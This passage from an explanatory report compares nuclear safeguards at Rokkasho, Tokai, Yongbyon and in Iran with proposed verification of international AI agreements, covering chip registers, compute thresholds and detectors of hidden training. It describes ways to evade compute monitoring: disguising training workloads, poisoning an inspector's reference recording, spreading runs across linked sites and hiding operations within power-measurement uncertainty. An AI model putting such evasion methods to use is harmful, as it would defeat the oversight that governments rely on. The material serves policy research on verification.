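Because measurement error could hide a theft, the IAEA chose to monitor the whole process at Rokkasho as well as weigh the plutonium. It aims to confirm "operations as declared", meaning that fuel, liquids and waste moved only along the routes the operator described. If inspectors can confirm this, a thief would have to get the material past the detectors as well as keep the loss within the measurement error.

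More than 50 measuring and monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems cover the plant. At the storage ponds, twelve cameras monitor the spent fuel from above, and six underwater cameras show whether transport casks leave empty. Radiation detectors in the canals record each passing assembly and its direction of travel. Other detectors count neutrons from curium, a radioactive element that travels with the plutonium, to estimate how much plutonium remains in the scraps of metal tubing and in the glass that holds the waste. The agency and the operator calibrated the tanks together, and software tracks the levels in the important ones, so a drop in one tank with no matching rise in the next would draw attention. Inspectors send samples to an on-site laboratory in vials with their own security system.

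The system was expensive and has weak points. Inspectors share many instruments with the operator and the Japanese government, and most of these came with no way to prove that their data hadn't been altered. Adding that protection afterwards cost so much that Ehinger and Johnson recommend separate instruments for each party wherever possible. Reviewing the camera footage also takes a lot of time. Ehinger and Johnson still rate trained inspectors walking around the plant as the most valuable resource.

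No one has tested these arrangements against a government trying to cheat. Japan has shown no sign of wanting to cheat, and Rokkasho has not started commercial reprocessing.

### The missing plutonium at Tokai

The accounts at Tokai show how much plutonium can seem to be missing from a plant even when nobody has diverted any. In January 2003 Japanese officials said that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than it should have since 1977, out of a total of 6.9 tonnes. The shortfall was nearly 26 significant quantities. The IAEA said the same month that the operators had measured some of the waste incorrectly, and UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* quotes the agency's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, as confident that nobody had diverted any material.

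In April the government published a revised account, reported in The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). About 106 kg had gone into the highly radioactive liquid waste, which the plant had stored or turned into glass. Another 29 kg had decayed, because one isotope of plutonium has a half-life of only about 14 years. A further 12 kg was probably stuck in the discarded fuel tubes. That left 59 kg, a little over seven significant quantities, with no specific explanation. The science ministry cited the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor makes, and the IAEA endorsed the new figures.

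The ministry's explanation is plausible. The expected total came from calculations by the reactors' operators, and nobody could measure the plutonium accurately until the fuel had dissolved. Ehinger and Johnson mention that studies of Tokai's records found consistent errors for each type of reactor. The remaining 59 kg is less than 1% of the plutonium the plant had extracted. But the accounts would have shown the same figure if someone had quietly taken 59 kg over 25 years, so confidence that nothing was stolen depends on the inspectors, cameras and seals.

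A separate case, at a Tokai plant that made plutonium fuel, was resolved more definitely. The Independent's *Japan's missing plutonium* (1994) reported that 70 kg was unaccounted for and that an American pressure group, the Nuclear Control Institute, wanted the plant shut. According to *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994), in the anti-nuclear campaigners' newsletter Nuclear Monitor, Japanese officials found the plutonium as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle it. A spokesman for the operator said nobody had expected so much to stay in the production line.

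### Chips are easier to count

None of this would happen with AI chips, which do not dissolve, decay or settle as dust in a cabinet. Each chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, so a data centre resembles the store of fuel assemblies, where the MUF should be zero. If a data centre begins the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 300, it should have 11,700 at the end. An inspector who finds 11,699 knows that one is missing, because there is no measurement error that could hide a theft.

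The IAEA's glossary lists other ways to conceal a theft, however, and most of them would work with chips. An operator can overstate how much material left the plant as waste. A data-centre operator could similarly report working chips as broken and scrapped, which is why the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues requires owners to prove that they scrapped old ones. An operator can also borrow material from another site for the inspection, or replace the missing item with a dummy. Inspectors at a fuel store can check for dummies with a radiation detector. At a data centre, they would have to run a computation on the chip or read an identity number that is difficult to copy.

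Undeclared chips are harder to find than undeclared plutonium. A large reprocessing plant is hard to conceal, whereas chips emit no radiation, and a few hundred in a warehouse would look like any other electronic equipment. Even a perfect count of declared chips would not reveal undeclared ones, and with about 15.8 million new chips a year, counting the declared chips is itself a large undertaking.

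### Proposals for a chip register

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the simplest version of chip counting, which needs no new technology. Governments would establish where the chips are on a starting date, using owners' reports and site visits or by watching the factories. Inspectors would then visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that the declared chips stay where they are. The paper also discusses chips that report their own location, which would spare owners most of the visits. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that warns of extinction from advanced AI.

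Advocates of a chip register would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Large clusters may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to spread work over many sites, so a register of buildings could miss important computing capacity. Chips also come through a narrow supply chain that a government can monitor. A register could begin at TSMC, recording each chip's number before its first sale, and follow the chip through the server maker and distributor to a data centre. At each handover, the sender's and receiver's records could be compared, as the IAEA does when one plant ships nuclear material to another and both weigh it.

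A year later, the same institute published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical body that would include a division for tracking chips. Outside monitored facilities, the treaty would ban any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limit is meant to leave ordinary people alone, since few individuals own that much computing power, while making a secret training run very slow. It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the limit. A single standard server with eight of Nvidia's B300s would exceed it, so many universities and medium-sized companies would have to place their machines under monitoring.

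Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips as well as registering new ones. They argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if rapid growth in output soon makes the existing stock a small share of the total. They do not trust voluntary reports, because Washington and Beijing would each assume the other was hiding chips. Their methods for finding hidden chips include sales records, electricity use, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. These resemble the ways governments look for secret nuclear plants and are similarly uncertain. They acknowledge that so much monitoring could leak commercial secrets and give authoritarian governments a new tool, but they think uncontrolled development of AI carries a greater risk of both tyranny and extinction.

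Current US law provides a small part of such a register. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States if the exporter reports the transaction, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Anyone who re-exports the chips or transfers them within a country must also report. Together with the licence applications, these reports should give BIS a fair record of where large consignments went in those five countries. They will not show whether the chips are still there a year later, which would require a physical inspection.

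### From counting chips to counting compute

Even a complete register would show only who has the chips. If the concern is how owners use them, inspectors have to account for computing time, which is more like plutonium in a tank because it has to be measured rather than counted.

Scher and Thiergart call the method "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a record of the jobs its chips have run, a verifier checks a sample of them, and the operator tries to show that the chips had too few hours left for a forbidden training run. This is a material balance with chip-hours in place of kilograms. The hours available are known almost exactly, but the hours spent on each declared job are not, because chips wait for data, jobs crash and staff run tests they never log properly.

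A small percentage of a large data centre's compute is also a serious amount. If the operator of a data centre with 100,000 H100s can account for 99% of its chip-hours in a year, the missing 1% equals 1,000 chips working all year. A developer who kept them busy 40% of the time would complete about 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is over the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The missing hours would be scattered among many machines and awkward to combine into one good training run. Still, converting from chips to compute brings back the measurement error that counting chips appeared to avoid. Checking whether a declared job is what the operator says it is raises separate problems.

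### No significant quantity of compute

The IAEA's figure of 8 kg for plutonium is at least based on a physical fact. A certain mass of the metal will sustain an explosive chain reaction and a much smaller mass will not, and 8 kg is a cautious figure based on that. Critics have argued for 4 kg or 1 kg, so the dispute spans a factor of eight. That range has changed little in decades because the physics is the same.

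Compute thresholds are much further apart. The EU uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10<sup>26</sup>. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> and require approval and monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup>. The highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest. They serve different purposes, because the EU wants paperwork and safety testing from the largest developers, whereas the treaty aims to stop progress altogether. Nobody has found the amount of compute at which a model becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and set their thresholds low because of the uncertainty. By their estimates, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, at about 4 and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, would already exceed the threshold for the ban.

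The American rule of November 2026 sets its limit as a speed, whereas the EU's limit is a total. The rule applies when a data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. An H100 scores 15,824 TPP, so the limit equals about 760 of them. At full speed they would perform 7.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers. In real training runs, chips spend much of their time waiting, and at 40% of full speed they would perform 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Dividing each total by that speed gives the time that a customer just below the limit would need, and the same calculation works for the draft treaty's 16 chips.

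| Total compute | Who uses the line | 760 H100s at 40% | 16 H100s at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Draft treaty, approval and monitoring | 9 hours | 18 days |
| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Draft treaty, ban | 39 days | 5 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | EU AI Act | about 1 year | 50 years |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | US order of 2023, revoked | over 10 years | 500 years |

The American limit is fairly tight by the standards of the largest models. A Chinese company that rented 760 H100s would need about a year to train a model at the EU's threshold, and few developers would wait that long. The draft treaty's 16 chips would need five years to reach its ban but less than three weeks to pass its lower threshold for reporting. People with small unmonitored clusters could therefore easily break the reporting rule, and the treaty would rely on them to obey it.

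The table also shows why a significant quantity for chips has to specify a number of days as well as a number of chips. Eight kilograms of plutonium is enough for a bomb whether a state collected it in a week or a decade. Chips keep adding to the total number of operations for as long as they run, and twice as many chips reach a given total in half the time. Numerical precision also matters, because by a plain count of operations, a developer who trained on 8-bit numbers would reach each threshold in about half the time. The draft treaty therefore uses whichever counting method gives the higher total.

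### Better algorithms

Compute thresholds also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen to a third of its previous level each year, as developers find better methods. A single invention can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

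If the trend continues, a model that takes 760 H100s about a year to train today would take them about four months next year and six weeks the year after. A fixed TPP limit would therefore allow much more capable models than intended. To keep the same protection, the draft treaty's limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to count the processors in ordinary people's computers.

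This is the main reason why the draft treaty restricts not only chips but also research into better algorithms, though its authors admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. It is also why the draft lets the head of its technical body lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change lapses after thirty days unless the member governments on the executive council approve it. The IAEA has never needed such a power, but it has had trouble changing the significant quantity at all.

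Supporters of export controls worry less about this. They want to keep a rival behind, and Heim and colleagues argue that the best models will still need the most chips. A threshold that rises with the leaders each year can still serve that purpose. Someone who fears a particular dangerous ability, such as help with a biological weapon, needs the threshold to fall instead. Both could use the same register of chips.

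### Adding chips together across sites

Limits on a single data centre are based on the assumption that a large training run needs a single data centre. During training, every chip works on a different batch of data, and the chips then have to combine their updates to the model before the next step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an update with one 8-bit number per parameter is 800 gigabits. Sending it at 25 gigabits a second, which is much faster than a home connection, takes about half a minute, and a run has to repeat this many thousands of times. Chips in one building exchange updates over far faster links. Developers who want to use several buildings can compress the updates, or let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before combining the results.

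Companies now train AI models across distant sites. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its new AI data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin over a dedicated network, so that both could work on the same training job. Earlier that year the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that it had trained further on computers around the world connected by the ordinary internet. Both cases differ from a giant training run carried out in secret. Microsoft owns its sites and laid its own connections, which outsiders can see. Prime Intellect started with a model that someone else had already trained and used reinforcement learning, in which the sites mostly send back finished answers and exchange much less data. Training a leading model from scratch over slow links without anyone noticing would be considerably harder.

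Scher and Thiergart nonetheless consider dispersed chips a serious difficulty for any treaty. A government that meant to cheat would have a strong reason to divide its chips, and they suggest that groups of as few as 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Inspectors might then have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Honest developers have no such reason to divide theirs, so their public methods probably understate what a determined state could do.

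Rule-makers have responded with broad definitions. The draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second, or if they work on a job together at any speed. The American rule counts "linked data centers" together, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Without that clause, a company could rent just under 12,000,000 TPP in each of fourteen data centres, or more than 10,000 H100s in total. That would be enough for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about nine months if the distance between sites caused no slowdown.

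The clause formally covers this, but enforcing it requires knowing which sites work together, and a serial number does not show that. Inspectors at Rokkasho could at least follow the pipes, whereas a chip inspector would need the network records of several operators, possibly in several countries. Some of those operators might not know what their customer was running elsewhere.

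## North Korea's 1992 declaration and telling permitted from forbidden computing

Accounting of the kind planned for Rokkasho begins with an operator's declaration, which inspectors must then check. North Korea made its first declaration in May 1992, and by July the IAEA had reason to doubt it. An inspector at a data centre would similarly have to check a list of computing jobs. In 2026 several research teams measured how well physical readings could help.

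### One declared separation

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement with the IAEA came into force only in April 1992. By then North Korea had been running a small graphite reactor at Yongbyon for about six years. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, calls this type of reactor ideal for making weapons-grade plutonium and estimates that this one could produce enough for a bomb each year.

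North Korea declared about 100 grams of separated plutonium, roughly an eightieth of a significant quantity. Its officials said technicians had removed a few damaged fuel rods from the reactor and processed them in a single campaign in 1990, using a large, unfinished plant they called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium, the waste and the residue inside the glove boxes. The residue contained a kind of clock. Plutonium from a reactor includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from almost nothing. If R is the number of americium-241 atoms for each remaining atom of plutonium-241, and T is the half-life, the time since separation is:

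t = T × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + R)

In mid-1992, plutonium separated one year earlier would have had about 5 americium atoms for every 100 of plutonium-241. After two years the figure would be 10, and after three years 16. The glove-box samples suggested that plutonium had been separated in 1989, again in 1990 and again in 1991.

The mixture of isotopes gave further evidence. Some of the plutonium-239 that forms in a reactor absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240. The longer the fuel stays in, the larger the share of plutonium-240, and chemical processing cannot change that share. Plutonium and waste from the same rods should therefore have the same share. North Korea's did not, which implied that the plant had processed other fuel. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had spent longer in the reactor than North Korea claimed.

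The samples could not show how much plutonium was missing from the declaration. The amount was at most a few tens of grams if the extra fuel came from a Soviet-supplied research reactor, but could be several kilograms if it came from the larger reactor. Albright, drawing on intelligence as well as inspections, put the possible total at 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or two bombs, but warned that such estimates might be high because nobody wanted to be caught underestimating. North Korea replied that waste from a 1975 experiment had mixed with the newer waste and that the IAEA had misjudged the irradiation. Some American and IAEA officials thought this might explain a few of the discrepancies, but not the glove-box results.

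### The special inspection

In autumn 1992 member states gave the IAEA intelligence about two apparent waste stores near the laboratory. Satellite photographs showed that one had been covered with earth and landscaped. The other was a two-storey building whose lower floor was hidden behind banked-up soil. Inspectors had visited that building in September and seen only one storey. Analysing waste from the hidden floor might have shown whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

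North Korea refused further access, saying that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency replied that a military site was not exempt if inspectors had reason to think it relevant. On 9 February 1993 the director general, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, which the safeguards agreement allowed when a state's own information was inadequate. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would withdraw from the treaty, and on 1 April the IAEA's board found it in non-compliance.

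According to a United Nations account, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect and accepted normal inspections at its seven declared sites. In spring 1994 it unloaded the reactor. The inspectors wanted to choose fuel rods from known positions in the core, since these would have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986. North Korea instead offered rods from the storage pond, where nobody could tell which part of the core a rod had come from, so the evidence was lost. In January 2003 North Korea declared that it was no longer bound by the treaty. It was the first member to do so, and still the only one when the International Peace Institute (2010) reviewed the case.

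Even in this case, measurement settled only part of the question of what counted as peaceful. Isotope ratios could help establish what had happened to the fuel, but they could not determine which plants North Korea should be allowed to keep. The treaty lets members separate plutonium under safeguards, as Japan does, so the laboratory was not a violation in itself. North Korea described its graphite reactors as power stations. In August 1994 American and North Korean negotiators agreed on the elements of a settlement, under which North Korea would seal the laboratory and replace its larger graphite reactors with a type less suited to making bomb material. These terms came from bargaining and were stricter than the treaty's.

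### Environmental sampling and the Additional Protocol

Inspectors began swiping surfaces for traces in Iraq in the 1990s, when they could not take ordinary samples from a bombed nuclear site and wiped the damaged equipment with cotton towels. The technique became a regular inspection measure in 1996. The IAEA says its instruments can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. From a single particle, analysts can work out whether the material has been in a reactor, how enriched it is, which process made it and how old it is.

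The Additional Protocol, which the agency adopted the following year, allows wider use of such sampling and gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that the original agreements focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to reveal secret ones. The protocol makes it much easier politically to investigate a suspect site, so inspectors do it far more often.

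States can decline to sign the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA counted as in force in 144 states in June 2025. Signing also doesn't immediately lead the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. For 2024, it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had both a full safeguards agreement and a protocol. For 61 others, it could reach that conclusion only about the material they had declared.

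### What an inspector could read in a data centre

A chip keeps no residue of the models it has trained, but its power use while running depends on the job. Inference only runs data forward through the model, whereas training also works backward to find how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. In a large training run, the chips also pause about once a second to combine their updates, so the whole building's power use rises and falls regularly.

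*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the number of chips, their steady use near full speed and the pattern of network traffic between them as possible signs of a very large training run. An inspector could also ask for the operator's logs of chip use, but the operator could falsify them unless the hardware protected them.

Saved copies of the model's weights are the closest equivalent to the fuel rods at Yongbyon. Developers save copies regularly during training to recover from crashes. An inspector could pick two successive copies, repeat the stage of training between them using the declared code and data, and check that the result matches the second copy. If a fraction *f* of the stages are false and the inspector checks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 10% false and 30 checks, that is about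 96%. This works only if the inspector chooses the stages and the operator has kept the copies. It also tests only declared work, so it would not reveal an undeclared job running alongside.

Data-centre inspectors are at a large disadvantage on timing. The glove boxes at Yongbyon still held evidence of work up to three years old, whereas a power signal is lost unless someone records it at the time. Inspectors would need their equipment in place before a run began.

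### Training or inference

Chips already report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and other readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings once a second on nine models of Nvidia chip and trained a classifier to recognise training. It was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged about 3% of other work. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the classifier. It detected between 43% and 87% of training hidden by disguises it had not seen, designed by someone who had studied an earlier version. Training spread over several chips was much easier to catch, and the classifier detected at least 99.6% of it on machines with up to eight chips. That is encouraging, since the training runs that governments worry about use thousands of chips. But the readings pass through software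 that the operator controls, so the method works only if the chip can protect them from tampering.

An inspector's own sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested this approach on a single Nvidia H200 in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They clamped a probe around the chip's power cables and made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. The weight update was the clearest sign of training. Disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, and a classifier trained on other disguises caught most of them, although one needed an extra test to be caught reliably.

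*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took the opposite approach, training a detector only on declared work and flagging anything that didn't match. On one H200, the detector caught at least 99.9% of recordings of forbidden training, including disguised training. It also detected all 188 short bursts of training hidden in inference, usually within a few seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

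One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, but if the rate held, separate monitors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving oddly together. The larger weakness is that inspectors have to make the reference recording on the operator's own chips. Kimpson found that adding 18 samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold cut detection of one kind of hidden training to zero. The monitor stayed quiet on declared work, so the inspector would have no warning of the problem. The recording serves the same purpose as an initial declaration, and it needs an independent check.

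Meters for a whole building would be easier to install than probes on every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the once-a-second rhythm of a large training run. It found at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings. That would still mean about three false alarms a day at each site, so the study also combined the results over a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, the detector caught 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise, which in small trials made training need 93% more compute. The power data were simulated because measurements from real data centres are proprietary. Equipment that smooths a building's power use, which operators may install for ordinary reasons, could also hide the rhythm.

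### How much computing, and of which kind

Recognising training does not establish how much of it took place. A power meter measures energy, and the energy needed for each operation varies with the numbers, their precision and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive a limit on the hidden operations, H, that a meter could miss:

H = [(r<sub>max</sub> − r<sub>min</sub>) × D + S] / r<sub>hidden</sub>

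D is the number of declared operations, each of which uses between r<sub>min</sub> and r<sub>max</sub> of energy. S is the uncertainty about cooling and other overheads, and r<sub>hidden</sub> is the least energy a hidden operation can use. Suppose an operator declares 100 operations that could each use between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. The inspector has to accept a total of up to 150 units. If the declared operations use only 100, the operator can use the other 50 to run 100 hidden operations at half a unit each, provided they fit into the machine's spare time.

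With measurements from Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case for hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work on 8-bit numbers runs faster than declared work on 16-bit numbers. Re-running the declared work and imposing other restrictions cut the figure to 0.059. If that applied to 100,000 H100s, an operator could still hide up to about 1.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations a year, more than the reporting threshold in the revoked US order.

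Many proposed rules would also require inspectors to tell one kind of training from another, such as permitted fine-tuning of an existing model from a forbidden new run. None of these experiments measured how accurately a detector can do that, and the building-level meter would detect the rhythm of both. The nearest figure is for inference. Rahman and Tajdari report that a system called WAVE identified different kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy, but its measurements added 1,200–5,300% to the running time.

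Training and inference may also become too alike for regulators to rely on the difference, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which notes that finished models become more capable when they use more compute to answer. In reinforcement learning, which Prime Intellect used across scattered computers, much of the work is generating answers and so already looks like inference.

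### Six layers of verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose combining several sources of evidence. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months. Under their proposal, inspectors would have to check both that declared work is what the operator says it is and that there is no undeclared work. The IAEA had the same two concerns about North Korea's report, and called them correctness and completeness.

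| Layer | Evidence it would provide | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Protected logs of each chip's activity | Designs that rival states trust; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips, to compare with the declared job | A proven method of analysis and suitable devices |
| Power meters and similar sensors | An estimate of total computing, to compare with re-run samples | Good predictions of how much power a job should use; tests for data designed to fool a re-run |
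| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Assurance that someone who knows will speak |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | A way to catch people who lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Findings that other countries can check |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. They expect that determined states could evade the three technical layers until much more research is done. The 2026 experiments fill in part of the third. Whistleblowing and interviews could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

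Several layers help most if they fail for different reasons. Six independent layers that each caught half of all violations would together miss only one in 64. But a government that can intimidate its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and the network taps and sensors both rely on secure computers that all sides trust. At Yongbyon, the evidence came from different sources. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong, and the photographs showed where to look next. North Korea's complaint about third-party information was an attack on the photographs.

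### The same model for civilian and military users

Even if inspectors could classify every computation perfectly, they would know only that an operator had trained a model of a certain size and was now running it for customers. They would not know whether the customers were hospitals or armies, because the chips multiply the same weights for both. The customers' questions would reveal more, but they are confidential and may not show the purpose. Plutonium accounts should eventually show the loss of a kilogram that went into a bomb, but an army can copy a civilian model without removing the original.

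This problem needs a different kind of rule, and Baker and colleagues give the example of requiring developers, before they deploy a new model widely, to test how far it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. That rule concerns what the model can do, so inspectors could check the tests without sorting the users. A ban on military customers would instead depend on contracts, identity checks and the provider's willingness to enforce them. Baker and colleagues add that even if a technical rule is perfectly verified, someone still has to work out whether it deals with the danger that prompted it.

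### Whether AI leaves a signature

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the British research institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that IAEA methods depend on physical materials with "unique, measurable signatures", whereas AI is general-purpose and consists essentially of software. They conclude that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI, and suggest a body like the US Food and Drug Administration to oversee the release of AI products.

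The recent experiments count against part of this argument, since large-scale training does have a measurable signature, at least on the chips and in the simulations tried so far. The argument is much stronger for finished models. A model's weights leave no traces on surfaces for an inspector to swipe, and Afina and Lewis are right that open release makes them even harder to contain.

In a 2023 study, Baker reaches a more hopeful conclusion about training on thousands of specialised chips. He thinks governments could accept disclosures about data centres because nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases. He estimates that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear inspections, or less. He notes that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker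 one, and recommends starting with an incomplete system for AI that governments could extend after a crisis. His conclusions assume that engineers first develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing what customers run on them.

Baker reports that the strongest inspection systems have had no known major failures, but they have faced at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, and some violations may have gone undetected. A treaty also needs more than detection. The IAEA caught North Korea's false declaration under the older, weaker system, and North Korea still built the bomb. Baker accepts that governments will probably tolerate less intrusion and expense for AI than they did for nuclear weapons, as long as they consider AI a lower security priority.

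## Iran's breakout time and the time needed to misuse a stock of chips

Detecting a violation helps only if other governments then have time to act. Negotiators who dealt with Iran tried to estimate that time by asking how long Iran, using the uranium and centrifuges it already had, would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. This is called the breakout time. A country that has the technology and material for a bomb but has not built one has nuclear latency. Latency can be lawful, as it is for Japan, which holds tonnes of separated plutonium.

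### The year of warning

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. Breakout time depends on how much uranium a country holds, how enriched it is and how fast the centrifuges work, and the deal limited all three. Iran could keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 200 kg of uranium. That is less than half of what one bomb would take, even if the uranium were already enriched to 5%.

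The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that these limits would have kept Iran's breakout time at its declared plants to at least a year for at least ten years. American intelligence agencies thought that making the rest of the weapon would also take about a year, and that Iran could do both at once. The limits were due to start expiring in January 2026, so the warning time would have shrunk after that even if everyone had kept to the deal. A State Department official called breakout time "a useful metric to help quantify" American goals. It reduced a long list of technical limits to one number that politicians could debate.

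President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step, and in February 2021 it stopped observing them altogether. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), by June 2025 Iran had installed more than 20,000 centrifuges and held about 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, nearly fifty times the deal's limit. Of this, 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60%. The American estimate of breakout time fell to as little as a week in March 2022 and "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

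State Department officials said that going back to the deal would not have restored the full one-year breakout time, because Iran had learned to run more advanced centrifuges. A country keeps that kind of knowledge even after it dilutes its uranium or ships it abroad.

### Why 5% uranium is most of the way to a bomb

Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. That number falls to 19 at 5% enrichment, about 0.67 at 60% and about 0.11 at 90%. Enriching to 5% therefore removes about 120 of the 140 uranium-238 atoms, going from 5% to 60% removes another 18, and going from 60% to 90% removes about half an atom. Centrifuges also have much less material to process at each successive stage.

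Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). Iran Watch, a website run by the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, calculated the work needed to fuel five bombs from different starting materials. It assumed a secret plant with 3,132 centrifuges, which would fit in the area of two ice-hockey rinks. The shares in the table are calculated from its figures.

| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Work remaining (SWU) | Share of work already done | Time at the plant |
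|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 22,425 | 19,464 | 0% | 496 days |
| Enriched to 5% | 2,136 | 5,987 | 69% | 153 days |
| Enriched to 60% | 167 | 561 | 97% | 15 days |

The exact shares depend on assumptions, such as how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. David Albright, who estimated North Korea's plutonium in the 1990s, told The Jerusalem Post that uranium enriched to only 3.67% is about 70% of the way to weapons grade. He was warning that diluting Iran's stock to that level, the limit in the 2015 deal, would still leave Iran with most of the enrichment work done.

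Each time is the remaining work divided by the plant's output, about 39 SWU a day. It doesn't include the time to build the plant and install the machines.

### What the IAEA can verify now

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of Iran's 60% enriched uranium, and the IAEA estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. On 12 June, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on 13 June.

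That September Iran and the IAEA agreed on procedures for inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November. Inspectors visited each undamaged site at least once, except a power station under construction, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, starting a war, and the agency stopped its work in Iran. Since then its inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station.

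In June 2026 the two governments signed a memorandum in which Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that month that inspections were going to happen (Euronews, *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'*, 2026), but they had not happened by November. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks. The agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

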